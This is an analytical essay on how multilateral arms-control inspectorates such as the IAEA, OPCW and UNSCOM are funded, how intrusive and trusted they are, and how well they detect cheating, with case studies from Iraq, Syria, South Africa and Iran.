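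Syria is a more serious case because the previous government hid parts of its chemical weapons programme. More than 100 locations may have been involved, and the OPCW's head called the work there the organisation's most complex and resource-intensive task. Yet the members decided to fund most of it through voluntary contributions, and set aside only about €440,000 of the OPCW's own money for it in 2026. Funding for routine visits to ordinary factories is therefore more secure than funding for the search for weapons a state is known to have hidden.

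Late payments make planning harder still, because an inspectorate cannot spend money it has not received. In a May 2026 statement on the IAEA's accounts, the EU (2026) reported that €124.2 million in regular contributions was outstanding, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. One proposal would raise the agency's cash reserve to a twelfth of its regular budget, or about €37 million, which would cover less than a third of the unpaid amount. The OPCW had to take €3 million from its own reserve in 2025, and 32 of its members were in arrears that November.

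The CTBTO had collected 95% of the dollar part of its contributions by the end of 2024, but only 84% a year later. By then 104 of its 187 signatories had paid in full. It has kept old monitoring equipment running to delay the cost of replacing it, but warns that it can't keep using equipment past its useful life indefinitely. The EU (2026) asked it to share its contingency plans for continued nonpayment by members.

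When contributions run short, an inspectorate may have to cut inspections for all its members, including those that paid on time. A government in a two-party treaty can pay for all the visits the treaty allows it, whatever the other side spends, but it may decide arms control is no longer worth the money. In 1995 an official review of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the United States would be unable to meet its funding obligations under all the agreements it was then considering, and would struggle to fully fund even those it had already joined.

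## Intrusiveness and who learns a party's secrets

Governments sometimes refuse inspections they could easily afford because of what the inspectors might learn. In the early 1930s, when the great powers were discussing limits on armies and air forces, France wanted inspectors to check compliance. Britain objected. Its Admiralty warned that inspectors might find out how far stocks of war material had run down, and the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that ministers were worried about what France, a friendly country, would learn. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and an inspection might have shown that the promise was worth very little. The United States similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

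### Depth, breadth, frequency and audience

In a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA warned that "frequent, thorough, and unrestricted" inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The three adjectives describe three dimensions of intrusiveness: frequency (how often inspectors come), depth (how closely they examine an item) and breadth (how many places they may enter). Britain's objection concerned a fourth dimension, the audience (everyone who receives what the inspectors learn).

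| System | Depth | Breadth | Frequency | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Count of covered warheads on one missile per visit | Declared bases | Up to 18 visits a year | The other government |
| Open Skies | Photographs of an agreed quality | The host's territory | Up to 42 flights a year over the largest hosts | Any party that asks for copies |
| IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Precise measurement of nuclear material | Declared plants and many other places | About 12 checks a year at the most sensitive stores | IAEA staff, who report their conclusions to governments |

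The number of parties affects the audience most directly, because the treaty text can hold the other three dimensions steady. For example, quotas in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe fixed the number of visits to each host however many partners it had, but NATO's shared database let 16 governments learn from a single visit. Demand for information also tends to grow with membership. According to a Stanton Foundation memo on verification, states with and without nuclear weapons may all expect a direct role in judging compliance with a future disarmament treaty that has many members, and the necessary information would have to be available to all of them.

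### Too little transparency or too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms control deal can fail even when it would make both sides better off. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough that secret arming is not worth the risk, which sets a minimum level of transparency. But inspectors who can find a hidden weapon may also learn where the monitored state's forces are weak, and the monitoring state could use that knowledge to attack or to win an arms race. There is therefore a limit to the transparency the monitored state can safely accept, and no deal is possible if that limit is below the minimum.

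The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the model's condition for honest behaviour is

[a + m(1 − a)] × L ≥ aG − c

Here a is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before anyone can react, and m is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons, c is the cost of trying, and L is the most the cheat can lose if the deal collapses. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because monitors notice it or because the state succeeds in arming and so reveals it.

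Suppose a is 10%, L is 1, c is 0.1 and G is 6. The monitors then need at least a 44% chance of noticing. If G rises to 9, perhaps because the treaty bans a weapon completely and a few hidden ones would matter more, they need 78%. If the host can safely accept only enough transparency to give monitors a 60% chance, the first deal is possible but the second is not.

How much inspection a host can accept depends largely on what else the inspectors would see. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed visits to such places to protect the regime, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. American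 officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

This explanation is hard to test, because a state with hidden weapons would also obstruct inspectors and could give the same reasons. The evidence for Iraq is unusually good, because captured recordings include Saddam and his officials discussing whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some very large arms races, but not how much of the spending it caused.

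The model has only two states, but its reasoning can be roughly extended to more. If all the parties receive the same reports, monitoring must reveal enough to reassure the most anxious party without revealing secrets that the most dangerous one could exploit. Suppose the United States and Russia could both accept any level of monitoring between 44% and 60%. A third party that posed a greater threat to Russia might lower the maximum to 40%, which is below the minimum, and the deal would fail. A small, distant country might change nothing. A new member could also help by making the deal more valuable to everyone, so that each party had more to lose by cheating.

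The parties don't all have to receive the same reports, however. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and tell the others only whether the host was complying. This would allow close inspection while very few people saw the details, provided that the monitors were impartial and no government had placed spies among them. Adding an outside monitor can therefore make a deal easier, even though giving the same information to another rival would make it harder.

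### Do larger treaties mean shallower inspections?

One might still expect inspections to become less intrusive as treaties grow, for the following reasons:

1. A state has secrets that it wants to keep from each government that might receive them.
2. Each new party adds a recipient.
3. Rules that apply to every party have to be acceptable to the most secretive one.
4. So the more parties a treaty has, the less closely its inspectors may look.

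Leaks strengthen this argument. If each recipient had a 2% chance a year of letting a report reach a hostile government, a state's yearly chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one treaty partner and about 44% with 29.

The Additional Protocol seems to contradict the argument that inspections become less intrusive as more states join. It applies in well over a hundred states, yet it lets inspectors take samples in buildings where the host says there is nothing nuclear. New START inspectors had no comparable right. One reason is that the secrets at civil plants are mostly commercial and so less dangerous. The raw data also go to the IAEA's staff instead of to every member government. And because each state decides whether to accept the protocol, it does not have to suit the most secretive state, and its wide access partly reflects who was willing to join.

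The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that the same inspectorate can have very different access depending on what it is inspecting. The IAEA monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but according to Coe and Vaynman, the deal provided no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Easy access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack.

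South Africa allowed much more. It signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 but did not disclose in its first inventory that it had built nuclear weapons. By then it had already dismantled the programme, according to the Belfer Center. Inspectors spent months checking the inventory against old operating records. In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that the country had built a small number of bombs and destroyed them. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), who had all worked on safeguards at the IAEA, put the number at seven, while other accounts say six.

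The agency added nuclear weapons experts to its team and widened the team's task to include the former weapons programme. South Africa invited the inspectors to every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). Mayhew and colleagues describe the access as "any time, anywhere". This access let the agency reconstruct what the country had done and check that no part of the programme remained.

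South Africa's government could be so open because it had little left to protect. A report from the time, *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, says the government claimed to have already destroyed the weapons' components, drawings and software. It had also handed over the uranium from the warheads for safeguards. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, but no bomb remained for them to examine. South Africa and the Additional Protocol both show that an inspectorate with many members can have broad access when the secrets are commercial or the weapons are gone, but they don't show that it could look closely at weapons still in service.

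### Showing a warhead to a state without one

Whether a nuclear warhead can be inspected at all can depend on who the inspectors are. Russian inspectors who studied an American warhead might learn about its weaknesses, but Russia already knows how to build one. Inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons might learn how to make a bomb. A warhead design, like the weights of an AI model, can't be taken back once somebody has copied it.

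Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons in any way. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this duty logically also limits what they may show the IAEA, whose staff come from many countries. Participants at a workshop held by Mayhew and colleagues likewise expected nuclear powers to share different information with each other than with other states or an international body.

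But an inspector who can't see the warhead has very little evidence to work with. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* asks how she could know that a pile of dismantled electronics came from a warhead and not from a hidden store of parts. If she can't weigh the nuclear material either, she can't tell whether the host has kept some of it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium left over from the Cold War, and they wanted the agency to confirm that it would never go back into weapons. The United States had already put 12 tonnes of such material under IAEA safeguards in 1993, but could withdraw it. Material placed under the new system would stay there indefinitely, and some of it would still be in the secret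 shapes used in warheads.

The negotiators considered four levels of verification. The easiest covered only unclassified material and needed no new system. The most demanding would have followed warheads from the moment crews removed them from their missiles. The negotiators chose to accept material in classified forms without trying to prove that it came from a warhead. This made the task manageable, but the system could show only that plutonium had left military use, not that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

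They looked for an instrument that could measure the material freely without being able to reveal a secret, and found none. The ordinary instruments measured too much, so they decided to put them behind an information barrier. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes the planned machine as a large box. The host would place a sealed container inside, and the machine would answer three questions:

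- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum for that site?

The machine used gamma rays to identify the plutonium and its mix of isotopes. The plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The machine combined the gamma-ray results with neutron measurements to calculate the mass. The inspector saw only a green light for yes or a red light for no, and the machine would stop working if anybody opened it.

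This protected the design but made the measurement less exact. If the agreed minimum was 2 kg and a container was supposed to hold 4 kg, the host could remove nearly half the plutonium and still get a green light. An IAEA inspector at a civil plant would weigh the material and notice.

The group also had to decide how many containers to check. It assumed losing about 1% of the stock could matter strategically, although the parties never formally adopted that figure. If a site had 5,000 containers and the host had emptied 50, inspectors would need to test about 225 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one.

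The plan for turning the material into reactor fuel relied on managed access. Inspectors would watch sealed containers enter a conversion plant, where workers would remove the classified features. The inspectors would then use ordinary safeguards methods to measure what came out. Once a year they would go inside under managed access to check that warhead parts were not piling up and that nobody had made a secret opening in the walls. The negotiators thought such plants would have to follow building plans that all three sides had approved.

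### What the initiative left unresolved

In its final report in 2002, the working group said it had found "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. Mayhew is more cautious. The three sides had worked out a method only for plutonium, and they had not agreed when material counted as permanently unusable for weapons. They had no official cost estimate, though an unofficial one was $10 million a year.

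The United States, Russia and the IAEA also had not finished working out how they could all trust the machine. A barrier that hides the measurements from an inspector would also hide a trick, such as a circuit that always turned on the green light. If the host supplied the machine, the IAEA would have to rule out such tricks. If the IAEA supplied it, American or Russian security officials would want to examine it by undisclosed methods and might never return it. The three sides agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could do so. The Bush administration did not support it, and the Putin administration was less interested than its predecessor.

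American and Russian scientists continued the work without the IAEA and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Their tests satisfied Russian security officials that the machine would protect secrets. The tests offered much less assurance to inspectors, and the IAEA would still have had to satisfy itself that the machine's results were genuine.

Adding the IAEA to the two nuclear powers meant that a third party had to trust the equipment, and made it more important to keep design information from inspectors. Two nuclear powers need secrecy even without a third party. Under New START, each side used covers to hide the design of its warheads from the other's inspectors. A two-party treaty on warheads would probably need information barriers too, though simpler ones might be enough.

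### Later work on warheads

From 2015 to 2019, Britain and Norway continued their joint work on warhead dismantlement with the United States and Sweden. Participants at a workshop discussed giving different members different information. Each warhead would have an electronic record, and states without nuclear weapons might receive only totals or scrambled versions of the records that they could check but not read. This could let a treaty add members without giving all of them the same secrets.

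Researchers have also proposed zero-knowledge methods, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a host wants to show that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. He secretly prepares two more bags, each with enough marbles to bring the total to 100. The inspector decides at random which extra bag to combine with which original, then counts the marbles in each combined pair. If the originals match, she counts 100 both times and learns nothing else. If they differ, the host can prepare extras that work for one pairing but not the other, so she has a 50% chance of catching him. After five rounds with fresh extra bags, her chance of catching him at least once is about 97%.

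For warheads, a weapon the inspector already trusted to be real would replace one of the original bags, and radiation measurements would replace the marbles. She might choose that weapon at random from missiles in service. Mayhew and colleagues consider the approach promising, but complicated and unfamiliar to the officials who would have to approve it. No treaty has yet used any system for confirming that an object is a warhead.

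It is also hard to say which system protects secrets best. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* that the field has no agreed measure of how much information a barrier leaks, or of how much leakage is too much. Each nuclear power therefore has to judge for itself, and a barrier that satisfies Britain might not satisfy Russia or China.

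## Trust in third-party inspectors

Parties that use an inspectorate have to trust several hundred people who work for somebody else, instead of trusting a machine as they would with an information barrier. Chayes noted in 2006 that the move from two-party treaties to international organisations had created a new source of distrust, because governments doubted whether the organisations were objective and whether they were competent. There are at least two other doubts.

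### Four doubts about an inspectorate

A government that relies on an inspectorate needs to know whether the inspectors are competent, impartial, discreet, and willing to report findings that powerful members don't want to hear. An excellent chemist can still leak secrets, and a discreet, impartial inspector can be too timid to accuse anyone. The inspected state usually worries most about bias and leaks, while the states that read the reports also need the inspectors to be competent and frank.

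Most of these doubts hardly arise when two parties inspect each other. An American officer who counted warheads at a Russian base worked for the government that would read his report. Russia could assume that he was biased and probably reported to an intelligence agency, and still admit him, because the protocol listed everything he was allowed to do. His bias did little harm because Russia did not have to believe him, but it would have mattered more to a third country deciding whether to believe the American or the Russian account.

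Two-party inspection therefore requires very little trust in the inspectors. An inspectorate can produce evidence for outsiders too, but only if everyone trusts it.

### Arrangements for earning trust

The IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries, and its statute forbids them from taking instructions from any government. Mixing nationalities makes a false report harder to arrange, because several people would have to go along with it. It protects confidential information less well, because one person is enough to cause a leak and a more varied staff has ties to more governments.

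States can also refuse particular inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and the state may object then or later. The agency must then propose someone else, although its Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board of Governors if they impede inspections. OPCW members may also reject named inspectors, but not after receiving notice of an inspection.

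The right to reject individual inspectors protects a state from those it thinks are hostile, but the state can also use it to get rid of good ones. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA said it had lost about a third of its core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. Iran was entitled to object to each of them, but losing them all left the agency with less expertise in the country where it probably needed it most.

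The OPCW divides important samples between approved laboratories in different countries, so that no single government controls the result. But Chayes recounts that the US Senate would approve the Chemical Weapons Convention only on certain conditions, including that all samples collected in the United States stay there. This condition protects American companies from foreign chemists, but makes results from American sites harder for others to confirm. Chayes thought it had caused serious problems and encouraged other states to make exceptions for themselves.

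The negotiators of the Trilateral Initiative found that instruments need checking too. The parties can build the equipment together, and they can also buy duplicates and let the host take one apart.

Most inspectorates, including the IAEA, let member governments vote on whether a state has violated its obligations. Inspectors then don't have to make the accusation themselves, but the accused state can dismiss the verdict as political, often with some justification.

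### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq had no say in who inspected it. UNSCOM could go anywhere at any time, but it depended on governments to lend it experts and equipment.

UNSCOM was good at its job. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*, Amorim (1999) told the Security Council that the commission had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them unfilled. It had also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq hid until 1995.

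UNSCOM's inspectors began listening to Iraq's security forces to find out how Iraq was hiding things. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how inspectors recorded coded radio messages with commercial equipment in 1996 and 1997, and how officials carried the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this. But the same forces also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to governments that wanted him removed.

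On 2 March 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* on a second operation, which UNSCOM's leaders had not authorised. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, and from March 1996 it sent the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relays worked for US intelligence and hid antennas inside them. The antennas picked up ordinary military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

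American officials told Gellman that they had wanted their own channel because a multinational body might stop operating. They had considered the danger of discrediting international inspection and judged discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the encrypted transmissions. Britain intercepted his message home and in May 1997 asked the Americans for an explanation.

Gellman's sources were anonymous, and some of those involved doubted the story. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who had led UNSCOM until 1997, pointed out that the relays stood outdoors in Iraqi hands and that Iraqi counterintelligence was always taking them apart. If three of 20 relays had contained antennas and the Iraqis had opened five at random, they would have had a 60% chance of opening at least one of the three. Repeated searches should have found something unless the antennas looked like ordinary parts.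 A White House spokesman admitted that the United States had gathered intelligence, but according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, he would not comment on whether this had been hidden from UNSCOM.

Iraq had long complained that UNSCOM's inspectors were spies, while the United States accused Iraq of hiding weapons. Gellman concluded that both were probably right. In November 1997 Iraq had expelled the American inspectors. Other governments rightly treated this as obstruction, but Iraq's stated reason looks much more credible in hindsight.

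Spying by inspectors does more damage to a third-party inspectorate than to a two-party treaty. Russia expected American inspectors to spy and limited their access accordingly. UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, had nearly unlimited access, which made it valuable as cover for spying, but its authority depended on using that access only for disarmament.

The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British bombing began, and UNSCOM never returned. The spying was not the only reason, since Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years. But Inter Press Service observed that after the spying was reported, Washington and London could no longer push for the old arrangement. Amorim's panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.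 The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, quotes the panel's report as saying that the relationship with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only", which meant governments could give the inspectors information but get none back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees.

### The OPCW and the attack on Douma

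The dispute over the OPCW's work in Syria was mostly about whether its managers had suppressed evidence. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. A finding that no chemical attack occurred would therefore have embarrassed three powerful members.

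In its final report on Douma, dated 1 March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon, but it had no mandate to say who had used it. That May, an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, was leaked. He thought the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. WikiLeaks later published an email from another inspector, who complained that edits to an early draft misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria, which had said from the start that the attack was staged, emphasized both documents.

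An OPCW inquiry reported in February 2020 that the two men, by then former employees, had breached confidentiality. The organisation's head said that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding mission and had worked without all the evidence, which Henderson disputed. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, charged with identifying perpetrators, published a much longer analysis that drew on outside specialists and examined the theory that someone had staged the scene. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. Russia rejected this finding too.

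The 2023 report is the strongest published evidence about Douma, and it supports the original finding. It doesn't settle whether managers handled the disagreement well in 2018. Investigators often disagree, and most disagreements end when better evidence appears. But the OPCW published only its agreed conclusion, so when the dissent leaked, the organisation seemed to have tried to hide it. The confidentiality rules that reassure states and witnesses also made it harder for the OPCW to answer its critics in detail.

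The staff also had to protect themselves from member states. On 13 April 2018, less than a week after the attack, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked near its headquarters.

### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran that morning and the visit never took place. The United States later joined the attack, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

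The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's significant quantities, although Iran would normally enrich it further before making a weapon. Inspectors have not been able to check where the uranium is since then. In its report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This reflects missing evidence and does not mean that Iran has diverted any uranium.

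Attempts to restore access have failed so far. On 9 September 2025, in Cairo, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on practical steps to resume inspections. Iran says that Britain, France and Germany destroyed this arrangement by pushing a critical resolution through the Board in November. The war resumed on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In June Grossi said that inspectors would visit the enrichment plants under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) described these visits as a key part of the deal. In September inspectors entered the Bushehr power station, but not the enrichment plants. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, a deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that Iran would keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the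 war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

The Board has voted against Iran three times since the crisis began. The November 2025 figures come from Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, and the September 2026 figures come from Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in breach of its safeguards agreement | 19 | 3 | 11 |
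| 20 November 2025 | Iran must report on its uranium and bombed plants without delay | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In a note published in September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna argues that the safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime, that Grossi never condemned attacks on plants the agency was safeguarding, and that pressure from certain states led the agency to reopen questions it had already settled. Mehr, an Iranian news agency, points out that Grossi is also running for UN Secretary-General. His candidacy gives him a reason to please powerful governments, but it is hard to say which way this would bias him, because he has to avoid a veto from the United States, Russia and China, which disagree about Iran.

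Iran's objection about secrecy is stronger. Iran says the inspections are meant to find out how much damage the bombing did. An inspector doing her job properly would report any tunnel or stock of centrifuges that had survived, which would tell the governments that bombed the site what was left to hit. Choosing more discreet inspectors wouldn't solve this, because the information would reach those governments through the agency's ordinary reports. But as with Saddam Hussein's palaces, a state that was hiding something could make the same objection.

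Some evidence suggests that the agency reports its findings regardless of whom they favor. In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed plants. This finding was inconvenient for anyone arguing for more strikes.

### Tips from members

UNSCOM borrowed so much from governments because it couldn't find hidden weapons alone. Other inspectorates have the same problem. They can buy commercial satellite images, but they have no spies and can't intercept communications, so states with good intelligence agencies decide much of what inspectors learn about secret sites.

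A government may pass on a tip to inspectors because it wants a treaty to work, or because it wants to damage a rival. Sometimes the information is false. In early 2003 the IAEA received documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff compared the names and letterheads with genuine ones and quickly found that the documents were forgeries. Most tips are harder to check, because the government supplying them won't reveal its source and the accused state can't examine the evidence. Mayhew and colleagues say that the IAEA uses intelligence from its members relatively rarely because it has to corroborate the information first.

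Inspectors can best use a tip to decide where to look. If they then take their own samples, their finding depends on those samples, whatever the informant wanted. The International Atomic Energy Agency did roughly this when it pursued questions about old undeclared sites in Iran. Some of those questions came from papers that Israel had taken from Tehran.

True tips can still produce a biased record. Suppose ten states each have one hidden site, and the governments with the best satellites know about all ten. Six of the states are rivals of those governments and four are allies. If the governments report only their rivals, inspectors may confirm six violations and never hear of the other four. Every finding would be correct, but the six states would have good reason to call the system unfair. A one-way rule prevents inspectors from spying for their informants, but it doesn't affect what the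 informants choose to send. It would help if more members had good intelligence of their own, especially members with different allies.

### Two inspectorates at once

Some states have dealt with the problem of trust by having two organisations inspect the same plants. In July 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up ABACC, a joint agency for inspecting each other's nuclear plants. The two countries were nuclear rivals, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That December, both countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that lets it inspect the same plants.

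ABACC gives Brazil and Argentina the main benefit of two-party inspection, since each country's nationals inspect the other's nuclear plants. That alone would not have satisfied other countries, because the two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's secret activities. The IAEA therefore inspects the plants too.

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, are European Commission employees. Euratom can penalise a company directly, while the IAEA has to deal with governments. When negotiators were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom amounted to Western Europe inspecting itself. Euratom's members wanted to keep it and avoid paying for two full inspections of every plant. Under a compromise that took effect in 1977, the IAEA uses Euratom's work but also takes its own measurements.

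When there are two inspectorates, both count the same fuel and seal the same doors. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share more equipment and laboratory work, and the IAEA shares instruments with ABACC too. This saves money but makes the second check less independent. If two inspectorates each had a 60% chance of noticing a theft, independently of each other, together they would have an 84% chance. If both relied on the same camera and somebody had tampered with it, the second inspectorate would add very little to the chance of detection. A second inspectorate would still make a false report harder to issue, because two sets of officials would have to accept it.

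States can also use a second inspectorate as a reason to refuse other checks. For decades neither Argentina nor Brazil accepted the Additional Protocol, and both pointed to ABACC as evidence of their good faith. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to treat the ABACC arrangement as a temporary substitute for the protocol when deciding whether to sell enrichment equipment. ABACC's inspections provide good evidence about declared material, but they don't give the IAEA the wider access that the protocol does.

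### Whether neutral findings are harder to dismiss

Iraq, Syria and Iran all dismissed inspectors' findings, and Russia rejected those on Syria, even though supporters of inspectorates often argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political than one government's accusations. Drawing inspectors from many countries is unlikely to change the mind of a state that is guilty or has just been bombed.

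Neutral findings seem to influence governments more when they have no stake in the dispute. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, after the organisation's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. On Iran, votes in favour rose from 19 to 23 between November 2025 and September 2026, and abstentions fell from 12 to 8. The Board's membership normally changes after the agency's annual conference in September, so the same governments probably sat for both votes. They may have found the agency's reports more convincing, but a second war and ten more months of refusal could also explain the shift.

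The claim also depends on the inspectors being neutral. UNSCOM's account of the missiles was no less accurate after March 1999, but anyone who wanted to reject it now had a good excuse.

Powerful states can ignore neutral findings. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Chayes notes that its findings were more accurate than American intelligence. The United States could not persuade the Security Council to authorise an invasion, and it invaded without authorisation.

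## Detecting cheating with two parties and with many

If American inspectors under New START had found four warheads on a Russian missile declared to carry three, they would have caught a false declaration. They would not have shown that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, because other missiles might have carried fewer than declared. Smith (2020), who had analysed the treaty for the Senate Intelligence Committee, considers this a serious flaw in *Verification After the New START Treaty*. He points out that ten warhead inspections a year covered only 2–3% of the Russian force, and he suggested that the United States treat any discrepancy as a breach of the overall limit. That would avoid an argument about proof, but a clerical error could then be treated as a violation.

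Detecting an anomaly, proving a violation and getting a response are separate steps. In a two-party treaty, one government takes all three, so it can move quickly, but no other government has to accept its conclusion. Large treaties divide the work. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how OPCW inspectors break down whether a state is complying into technical questions they can answer by measurement. The 41 governments on the Executive Council then judge what the results mean, and need a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, to decide substantive matters. The full membership can suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures, but only the UN Security Council can authorise force. Some of the convention's negotiators never accepted that the Executive Council should judge compliance, and thought each state should do so for itself.

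Most anomalies in a large treaty have mundane causes. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the first declarations due under the Chemical Weapons Convention had not arrived, and the United States had been late with its own declaration of chemical plants. The OPCW called such lapses "implementation deficiencies" and offered help. This was sensible, since many governments had underestimated the paperwork, but it also means that a state with something to hide can seem merely disorganised for a while.

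### Fifty visits among two parties or twenty

Imagine a treaty under which each party has 100 declared sites. One party is cheating at five of its sites, and inspectors visit 50 sites a year, chosen at random from the whole list. With two parties there are 200 sites, and the chance that the inspectors miss all five bad ones is

150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 × 146/196 ≈ 0.23

They have about a 77% chance of visiting at least one. With twenty parties there are 2,000 sites, and the same 50 visits give them a 12% chance. They would need more than eleven years to reach 77%.

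The drop comes from spreading the same number of visits over more sites. If the twenty parties paid for 500 visits, the chance of detection would return to 76%. If two parties had 1,000 sites each, the chance would be 12%, the same as with twenty parties. Adding parties makes cheating harder to detect only if inspections don't keep pace with the number of sites. The flat budgets of the IAEA and the OPCW suggest that this is a real danger.

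A low chance of detection also means that the penalty has to be larger. If p is the chance of being caught, L is what the cheat loses if caught and G is what it gains if not, cheating doesn't pay when

pL ≥ (1 − p)G

The penalty has to be worth only about a third of the gain at 77%, but more than seven times the gain at 12%, and a large membership may find it hard to agree on anything so severe. Both percentages are optimistic because they assume that every visit to a bad site leads to a penalty. If half of those visits produced proof and half of the proven cases led to a penalty, the two-party chance of a penalty would be 19%. Visiting every site every year would raise it only to 25%.

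Slow detection weakens deterrence further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two governments deciding whether to hold back their AI programmes, notes that a cheat loses less when caught late, so the parties need more monitoring to deter cheating. A violation that inspectors are likely to find only after a decade may have served its purpose by then.

The example also assumes that all five bad sites are on the declared list, but a cheat could leave some or all of them off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the general rule that a system is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is, because a sensible cheat will choose the route least likely to get it caught.

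### Choosing where to look

Inspectors can do much better than by choosing sites at random if they know something about the sites. Suppose analysts narrow the twenty parties' 2,000 sites down to 200, and three of the five bad ones are on the shortlist. If all 50 visits go to the shortlist, the chance of visiting at least one bad site rises from 12% to 58%. But if none of the five is on the shortlist, the chance falls to zero.

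Inspectors could hedge by keeping ten visits for the other 1,800 sites. That would lower their chance of detecting cheating to about 50% when the shortlist is good and give them less than a 3% chance when it is useless. That small gain is a weak reason to hedge in any one year. A better reason is that no government could then be sure that a site was safe from inspection because it looked innocent.

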